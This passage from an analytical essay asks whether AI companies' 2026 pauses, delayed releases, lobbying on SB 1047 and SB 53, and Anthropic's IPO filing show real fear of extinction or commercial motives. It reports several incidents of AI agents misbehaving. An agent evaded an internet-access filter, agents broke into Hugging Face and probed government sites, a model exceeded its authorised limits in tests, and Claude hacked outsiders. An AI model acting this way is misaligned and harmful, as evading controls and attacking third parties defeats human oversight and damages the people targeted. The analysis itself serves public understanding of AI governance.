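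OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

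Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI lost whatever extra revenue the new model would have brought, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Some of that revenue may never have come in anyway, because business customers would be reluctant to give their files and passwords to an agent that ignores limits.

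These pauses fit the view that companies slow down when danger becomes visible. Like OpenAI's spending on monitoring, they are weak evidence of fear of extinction, because a company worried only about lawsuits and lost contracts would have paused too. A company that continued without a fix could find it hard to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

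His example was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought agents might be capable of this within 6 to 12 months. That would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing afterwards. A reader who thinks extinction is impossible could accept this part of his argument.

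Under the pacing Amodei described, companies would keep training models, but more slowly, and outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time to align and protect the models. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing and saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

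Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared. The release is consistent with what Amodei wrote, because the model was presumably almost finished and he had not promised to stop releasing models. It also shows that the word "pacing" rules out little until someone attaches a number to it.

### What Anthropic announced in November

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei attached some numbers. He announced restraint at all three points:

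- Training: Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- Internal use: Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capability research for its first 14 days.
- Release: Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Many headlines mentioned only the training delay, and some described it as a delay in release. Scripps News reports both the training delay and the postponed launches, and quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to weak safeguards against misuse. Existing products were unaffected. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so its customers already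 had new models.

Anthropic plans to use the extra six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur adds that before using major new algorithms in training, the company is checking whether people will be able to monitor the resulting models.

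This delay is unusual among those of 2026 because there was no new incident, but it isn't independent of the earlier ones. Amodei had written in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, and the November delay looks like an attempt to follow that advice. Rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims overblown.

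Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. A delay for security is weaker evidence of fear of extinction than a delay for alignment work would be, because any company would protect its trade secrets. Anthropic might have planned the alignment work from the start or added it later.

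The prospectus also helps establish whether the delay happened at all. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside will see training begin. But a false statement to investors could expose Anthropic to legal action, so the blog's author believes the company did postpone something. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check the rest by recording when the run begins and comparing that date with plans written before October.

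### How much the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". How much Anthropic gives up depends on what it would otherwise have done with the time. During the delay, it can still use its chips to serve customers or run experiments. If the delay produces a better-aligned model, Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time later through fewer failures and repairs.

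Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening and finished the day up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The essay shouldn't get credit for the whole rise, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. Investors may also have seen the delay as a sign that Anthropic was confident of its position. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing, but it weakens the claim that Anthropic's leaders had to defy investors to make that decision.

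Critics who want a much slower industry think the measures are too small. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but objects that it is still racing towards superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei should if his only worry is that China would go ahead, but his other two reasons would apply even to a worldwide pause.

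### Separating the causes

Most of the delays in 2026 have an explanation that doesn't involve extinction.

| Delay in 2026 | How long | Stated or apparent cause | Known commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos-class models | Four months | Possible use in cyberattacks | Part of a lead of several months, on Amodei's estimate |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About two weeks for the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 | Government order | Frustrated customers |
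| Some OpenAI training, July and August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Breach of Hugging Face | Not published |
| Some Anthropic training, summer | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | Also paused work on new product features |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | No end date announced | Agent escaped internet controls | Not published |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | Model exceeded its authority in tests | Lost sales of the new model |
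| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Security of weights and alignment | Possibly much of its lead over rivals |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Until misuse detection improves | Possible misuse | "Costly delays", according to Amodei |
| Use of new Anthropic models in capability research | 14 days each | Risk of recursive self-improvement | Probably small |

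The table can't rule out fear of extinction as a motive, because a stated reason isn't always the only one. An executive who fears extinction may talk about cyberattacks because lawmakers and customers find them easier to believe in. An incident can also make a vague fear specific. If Anthropic's leaders already thought that an uncontrollable AI system might end humanity, seeing agents attack targets nobody had chosen would give them a new reason to act on that fear.

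Some of the delays are harder than others to explain without a fear of extinction. The White House order is enough to explain the June suspension. Lawsuits, angry customers and embarrassed staff could explain the pauses after break-ins. Withholding Mythos for four months is harder to explain commercially, although Anthropic could have been liable if criminals had used it to attack a hospital. The November training delay falls in between, because customers also benefit from better security and alignment.

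The 14-day wait is the measure most closely connected with losing control of AI. Customers will not notice it and no law requires it, so it would be strong evidence of sincerity if it involved a substantial sacrifice, but the sacrifice may be very small.

### What a 14-day wait does

Researchers don't stop working during the wait. They continue with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If a new model makes research r times as fast as the old model does, a wait of w days costs

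w × (1 − 1/r)

days of progress. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster, so that r = 1.2. A 14-day wait then costs about 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait costs seven days. Anthropic might also have spent part of the 14 days testing the model before letting staff use it, which would make the true cost smaller still.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That would delay research by 10 to 15 days for each generation of models if r = 1.2, and by 30 to 45 days if r = 2. The rule would therefore slow research most when AI was speeding it up most. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous post hostile to the proposal, reports that Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs more or less of what drives the reaction. The arithmetic supports the comparison, but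 only for long waits.

The exemption for safety work weakens the rule. If an engineer uses the new model to build a better monitoring system, and the same code later makes training more efficient, the wait has not delayed that improvement. Outside evaluators could inspect how Anthropic classifies its projects, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not commit Anthropic to publishing a record of which jobs used the new model.

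### Six weeks on a capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score that combines its results on many benchmarks. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks are worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points.

If the leading American developers are three months apart, about 3.5 points separate them, and Anthropic's delay gives up nearly half of that. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart, so the usual gap may be smaller, and a six-week delay could use up all of it. He also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which corresponds to 7 to 14 points. The delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. These comparisons rely on Amodei's description of the gaps, and he benefits if the sacrifice looks large.

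Anthropic could therefore lose first place by delaying six weeks, without much affecting when somebody builds a model of a given ability. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Gaining even one year would take almost nine such delays, and every other leading developer would have to slow down just as much.

The newest scores show no obvious slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in almost 13 months, or about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's estimate of the trend. This period includes the months when Anthropic held back Mythos and both companies paused some training.

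But two models are a poor basis for measuring the effect of a short delay. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. If it could have released Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks earlier, the rise would have been 17 points in exactly a year, instead of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year and an earlier one of 15 also differ by one point. Scores change slightly, too, when Epoch revises its tables. OpenAI's o1, for example, has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in another.

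### Why a steady trend is weak evidence

The trend shows how fast AI improved, but measuring the effect of restraint also requires knowing how fast AI would have improved without it. Pauses could have slowed progress while AI's growing help with research sped it up. METR found that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, though METR's range for well-specified tasks was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

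At the bottom of METR's range, a trend of 14 points a year would become about 18. If every leading developer then lost 11 weeks of the year to pauses, the index would rise by 18 × 41/52, or about 14 points. Anyone looking only at the index would see an unbroken trend and conclude that the pauses had achieved nothing. These figures are only illustrative, because METR studied one company and its measure doesn't translate directly into index points. The same trend could also appear if the pauses really had achieved nothing and AI's help had only made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

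The index also tracks the best model from any developer. Suppose Anthropic would have released a model scoring 170 on 1 March, and a rival releases one scoring 169 on 15 March. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the best score is one point lower from mid-March to mid-April and then recovers. Anthropic loses a month in first place, but the long-term trend hardly changes. Freedom Bunker lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its training run. If that list is right, customers still had new frontier models to buy, and the best public score could rise without Anthropic.

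A company that sees a rival slow down may slow down a little too, as the companies in Gan's race model do, or it may hurry to take the lead. A single trend line for the whole industry would show neither reaction.

The six-week delay can't affect public scores until well into 2027, because a model that begins pretraining in January still needs further training and testing. The September pauses may also take months to appear. By contrast, withholding a finished model lowers the public score immediately, even if the company's research continues at full speed. The index could therefore fall below its trend when research hasn't slowed, and a real slowdown might not lower it until months later.

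Earlier years show that the trend does a poor job of separating the effect of restraint from other influences. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, the best score rose by about 16.5 points, or roughly 9.5 a year. Progress was slower than in 2026, even though several developers paused in 2026 and no frontier developer had announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Better methods, more compute and larger budgets evidently affect the index more than a few weeks' delay.

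Dated records from inside the companies would provide a better test. Evaluators could compare when each training run was planned to start, when it actually started, when staff began using the finished model, and when customers got it. They could also test withheld models such as Model 2 on the same benchmarks as public ones. If Anthropic's internal scores kept rising at the old rate while it postponed releases, the restraint affected its products but not its research. If its internal progress fell behind its own forecasts while rivals that hadn't paused met theirs, the delay probably slowed that progress.

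## What lobbying and marketing show about commercial interest

Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, so restraint doesn't always cost a company money. Warning people about extinction can be profitable too, but critics who say companies do it for profit need evidence that the warnings make money and that executives issue them for that reason. A company's position on legislation is another test of its motives, since a company that sincerely wants protection against extinction should sometimes support a rule that hurts its own business.

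### Four ways a warning could pay

An investor who hears that a product could end humanity may conclude that it could also transform the economy. A rise in a company's value after a warning that contained no other news would confirm that companies exploit this, as would internal messages showing that executives timed warnings to help raise money. The market evidence is mixed. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and Altman and Musk agreed, according to a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. But Amodei's warning came with a proposal to improve products more slowly, and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.

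Warnings may also help with recruitment. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. One extra employee wouldn't add that much revenue, but even a small advantage in hiring could be valuable. The company could measure the effect by comparing how many candidates accepted its offers, and how many turned down better-paid jobs to do so, before and after a prominent warning. Fear can also drive people away, as it did Jacob Coxon.

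Some customers prefer a cautious supplier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that year that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Contracts that Anthropic won because of its safety record would confirm this preference. But a bank can want an agent that follows instructions without believing that AI could kill everyone, so its business would reward a supplier's reliability more than its warnings about extinction.

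The last route is legislation. A rule with a fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear, and a rule that requires developers to monitor users is especially hard for companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone can run a copy. The best evidence that a company was using legislation this way would be that it supported a rule its rivals had to pay for but opposed an equally protective rule it had to pay for itself.

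The timing of AI companies' appeals for slower development gives critics some grounds for suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Open-weight models are often cheaper, and many are Chinese. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about these models. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing "very suspicious", but she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety".

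Open-weight models carry a distinctive risk because other people can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and then distribute the altered version. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the potential for misuse outweighs the benefit to security researchers. A company can therefore point to a real problem with its rivals' products and also profit from regulation that restricts those products.

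### Positions on SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have put legal duties on the same companies that were warning about catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. These requirements would have fallen on OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and a few others, since almost no startup was training models that expensive.

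OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Altman had told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. But in August 2024, OpenAI objected that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government. The two positions are compatible in principle, but Congress wasn't close to passing a comparable law, so OpenAI was opposing the only such rule it was likely to face. Meta had a further reason to object because it published its models' weights, and the bill could have left it responsible for modified copies unless whoever modified them had spent at least $10 million on the changes.

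Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his company xAI. His motive is unclear, because xAI was behind the leading companies and might have gained if they had slowed down. Anthropic's support is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, but the company gave it only after bargaining for a weaker bill. Newsom vetoed the bill. The episode is evidence against the idea that large AI companies generally welcome strict safety laws as a way to hold back competitors.

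SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and could comply at little cost, because it already published a safety framework. Rivals that published less had more to do. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it doesn't support David Sacks's charge that Anthropic was using state laws to hurt startups. It could still hurt a medium-sized competitor. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and about 0.03% for Anthropic, which took in around $35 billion in the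 year to September 2026.

Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than passed, and that other parties limited its strength. This would be better evidence than the endorsement, because stronger duties would have cost Anthropic more. So far Amodei is the only source for this, though legislative staff or Anthropic's letters to them could confirm it.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

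By October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has campaigned for state AI laws, says the bill would override significant parts of state law, with wording apparently meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He thinks it has some good provisions but would also make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a system. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the bill is stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing, given how many state rules it would cancel.

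A single national law would save every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals, the expense of complying with different state laws. The draft is therefore good evidence that Anthropic shares the industry's interest in fewer separate rules, but not that it is plotting against competitors. If the federal rules turned out to be weaker, people who rely on state protection would lose some of it.

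*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, argued that the government should have the power to block model releases. If Calvin describes the draft correctly, Anthropic proposed a weak form of the power that its chief executive had publicly demanded. Anthropic may have been making concessions to win votes. Dated versions of the draft would help to test this by showing whether the override of state law was there from the start or was added after lawmakers asked for it.

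### Money in elections

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The group's main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that favours one national framework over separate state laws. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

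Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, gave money to defeat politicians who want stricter state rules, but he gave as an individual, so his money doesn't establish OpenAI's position. Anthropic's donation supports rules that would bind Anthropic. It was only about 0.06% of a year's revenue, so the bigger risk to the company was probably hostility from politicians on the other side. Total donations may be higher than those disclosed, because some advocacy groups don't have to name their donors.

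### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Many politicians are suspicious when AI companies call for regulation. Within days of Amodei's September essay, US vice president JD Vance described AI companies as "begging" for regulation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that none of the executives endorsing restraint had named a model that it would delay. Anthropic partly answered that complaint when it delayed its next training run in November.

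Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, makes a more careful criticism. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are spending enormous sums and have little to protect them from cheaper competitors. He therefore wants governments to set the rules and warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Even an honest executive may find it easier to notice the dangers a rival creates, so von Thun's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying.

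Calvin took up the same question with Amodei in October 2026, asking in effect what kind of company Anthropic is. He listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Four concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy use of compute to accelerate its research, and Claude's growing role in that research. Two others are that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and that it wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

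The remaining three are about how Anthropic deals with Washington. The first is the draft bill. The second is a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said that incidents where Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back. The third is a comment, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

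Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and predated his appeal for a slower pace. He defended the rule changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then listed decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, though most could also have helped the company in some way.

| What Amodei cites | Cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
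|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | Rivals have to match some of its existing practices |
| Strict filters on biological questions | Frustrated scientists, some of whom may prefer a more permissive rival | Less risk of blame for a biological attack |
| Withholding Mythos-class models | Part of its lead | Less risk of blame for cyberattacks |
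| Asking for government power to block models | Public attacks, and possible bans on its own models | Possible bans on rivals' models |
| Its clash with the Pentagon in February 2026 | Serious risk to the company's future | Goodwill among staff and some customers |
| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Friction with partners it depends on | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Chinese developers find it harder to learn from its models |
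| Detailed reports on the dangers of its models | Staff time and bad publicity | A reputation for candour |

Anthropic's biological filters are some of the strongest evidence that it cares about more than its reputation. Amodei says that the company blocks many harmless questions so that it misses very few dangerous ones, and that competitors use this against it when selling to scientists. A company worried only about its reputation could have chosen a looser filter, as Anthropic's competitors apparently did. But the filters guard against people misusing AI, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders fear losing control of AI itself.

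The Pentagon dispute is even less related to extinction. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large loss for a principle, but the principle had little to do with the alignment problem.

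Export controls are the most ambiguous item. Amodei says they let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength, and his support has caused trouble with business partners. The controls also restrict the companies that are undercutting Anthropic on price. OpenAI's position isn't clear enough for a comparison. Mowshowitz says the company has stopped supporting the controls, while Tom's Hardware reports that it now backs a push in Congress to tighten them.

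Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's claim that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier poses a more basic difficulty. If he is right, buying more chips and building stronger models serve safety as well as profit, and nothing on Calvin's list about speed could count against him. The claim can be tested only when staying at the frontier conflicts with a specific precaution. Anthropic used to promise to pause in that situation, but it dropped the promise because of competition.

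### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also lists the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation as risk factors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

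The length of a company's risk factors is weak evidence of fear. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and those in Meta's original filing at 15,600. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Investors can sue a company for hiding a serious danger, so company lawyers have good reason to mention every danger they can think of.

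Investors don't necessarily treat these dangers as a sign of a valuable product. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models might keep AI companies from growing as planned. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

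Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. This is almost the opposite of what the headlines suggested. If executives thought that frightening people raised the share price, the filing was an obvious place to do it. His reading therefore counts against the theory that extinction warnings are mainly a sales pitch to investors. It also raises the question of which audience Anthropic tells what it really thinks.

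The filing and Amodei's essay differ most on AI that improves itself. TheWrap quotes Amodei as writing in September that this must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz says the prospectus makes it the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment filed on 2 November added that Anthropic might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. A safety researcher could read that as a warning, and an investor as a promise of growth.

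### The price of withholding models

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus, seen by Reuters in September, explains why withholding a model is expensive for the company. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that the draft describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, so they could leave quickly if they preferred a rival's newer model.

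The draft describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It calls the return on this work unclear but predicts that the market will reward reliable and secure AI. It doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filed version adds two points: the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and the rest of the industry may not adopt similar precautions.

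Anthropic's spending commitments make such judgement calls harder. By 10 November, the company had promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, about twice the company's revenue for the previous 12 months. Anthropic has raised enough cash to survive a bad year, but it must pay most of its computing bills whether or not it has a new model to sell. A long pause would therefore cost much more now than in 2022, when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude.

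Shareholders have less power over the decision than they would at most companies. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it. The law also requires the company to balance profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. If Anthropic moves too fast, Amodei can still blame rivals, but he would therefore find it harder to blame investors.

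### Two decisions about going public

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, it raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above its proposed range, and the price rose 17% that day to $97.17 while the wider market fell. Investors clearly weren't put off by reading that the product might endanger humanity, but that doesn't show the warning attracted them, because they had also read that quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

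Altman made the opposite choice. In June, OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares, but on 12 September he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so listing then would have meant explaining the attack to investors, which would probably have lowered the share price. OpenAI still plans to list in 2027, and it can raise private money in the meantime.

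The date of a company's share sale is very weak evidence of what its leaders expect AI to do, because it depends on the company's need for cash, its legal troubles and the state of the market. Dave Karpf took Amodei's refusal to postpone the share sale as a sign that he wasn't worried enough. By that standard, Altman would seem more worried than Amodei, but few of the critics who doubt Anthropic's sincerity would accept that conclusion.

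### The pledge of 5% of Anthropic's shares

Before listing, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the offering price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth roughly $75 billion, about 40 times what the thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Buyers of the shares knew about the pledge and could offer less for them, so most of the cost should fall on the founders, staff and earlier investors. The sacrifice is large if the fund gives the money away. But the fund will be a limited liability company inside Anthropic. Unlike a private foundation, it won't have to distribute at least 5% of its assets or disclose as much about its spending. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the pledge was more an intention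 for the future than "an act now". The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of trying to win public favour while keeping control.

Anthropic says the fund won't pay for lobbying or political donations, and its shares will carry no votes, which rules out two ways of using the money to gain power. The company's main example of a problem the fund might address is job disruption. The pledge may therefore be strong evidence of generosity, or of a wish to calm public anger about unemployment, without being much evidence of fear of extinction.

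### Supporting a rule against one's own interest

A company can believe a warning that it profits from, just as the founders of a smoke alarm company can worry about fires. The best evidence of its motives therefore comes from cases where it supported a law that would hurt its business.

Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is one such case, since the bill would have subjected Anthropic to audits and possible lawsuits while exempting nearly all of its smaller competitors. Anthropic's request for a stronger SB 53 would be another, if someone other than Amodei confirms it. Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research. The law would bind Anthropic, but he wants every frontier developer to face the same wait, so Anthropic wouldn't have to fall behind.

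The boldest case is Amodei's demand in June that the government be able to block dangerous models. That same month, the White House issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its own models, so such a power posed a real commercial risk. The leaked draft bill weakens this example. If its final version would let officials block a model only in extreme circumstances, Anthropic will have asked Congress for a much weaker rule than the one it demanded in public.
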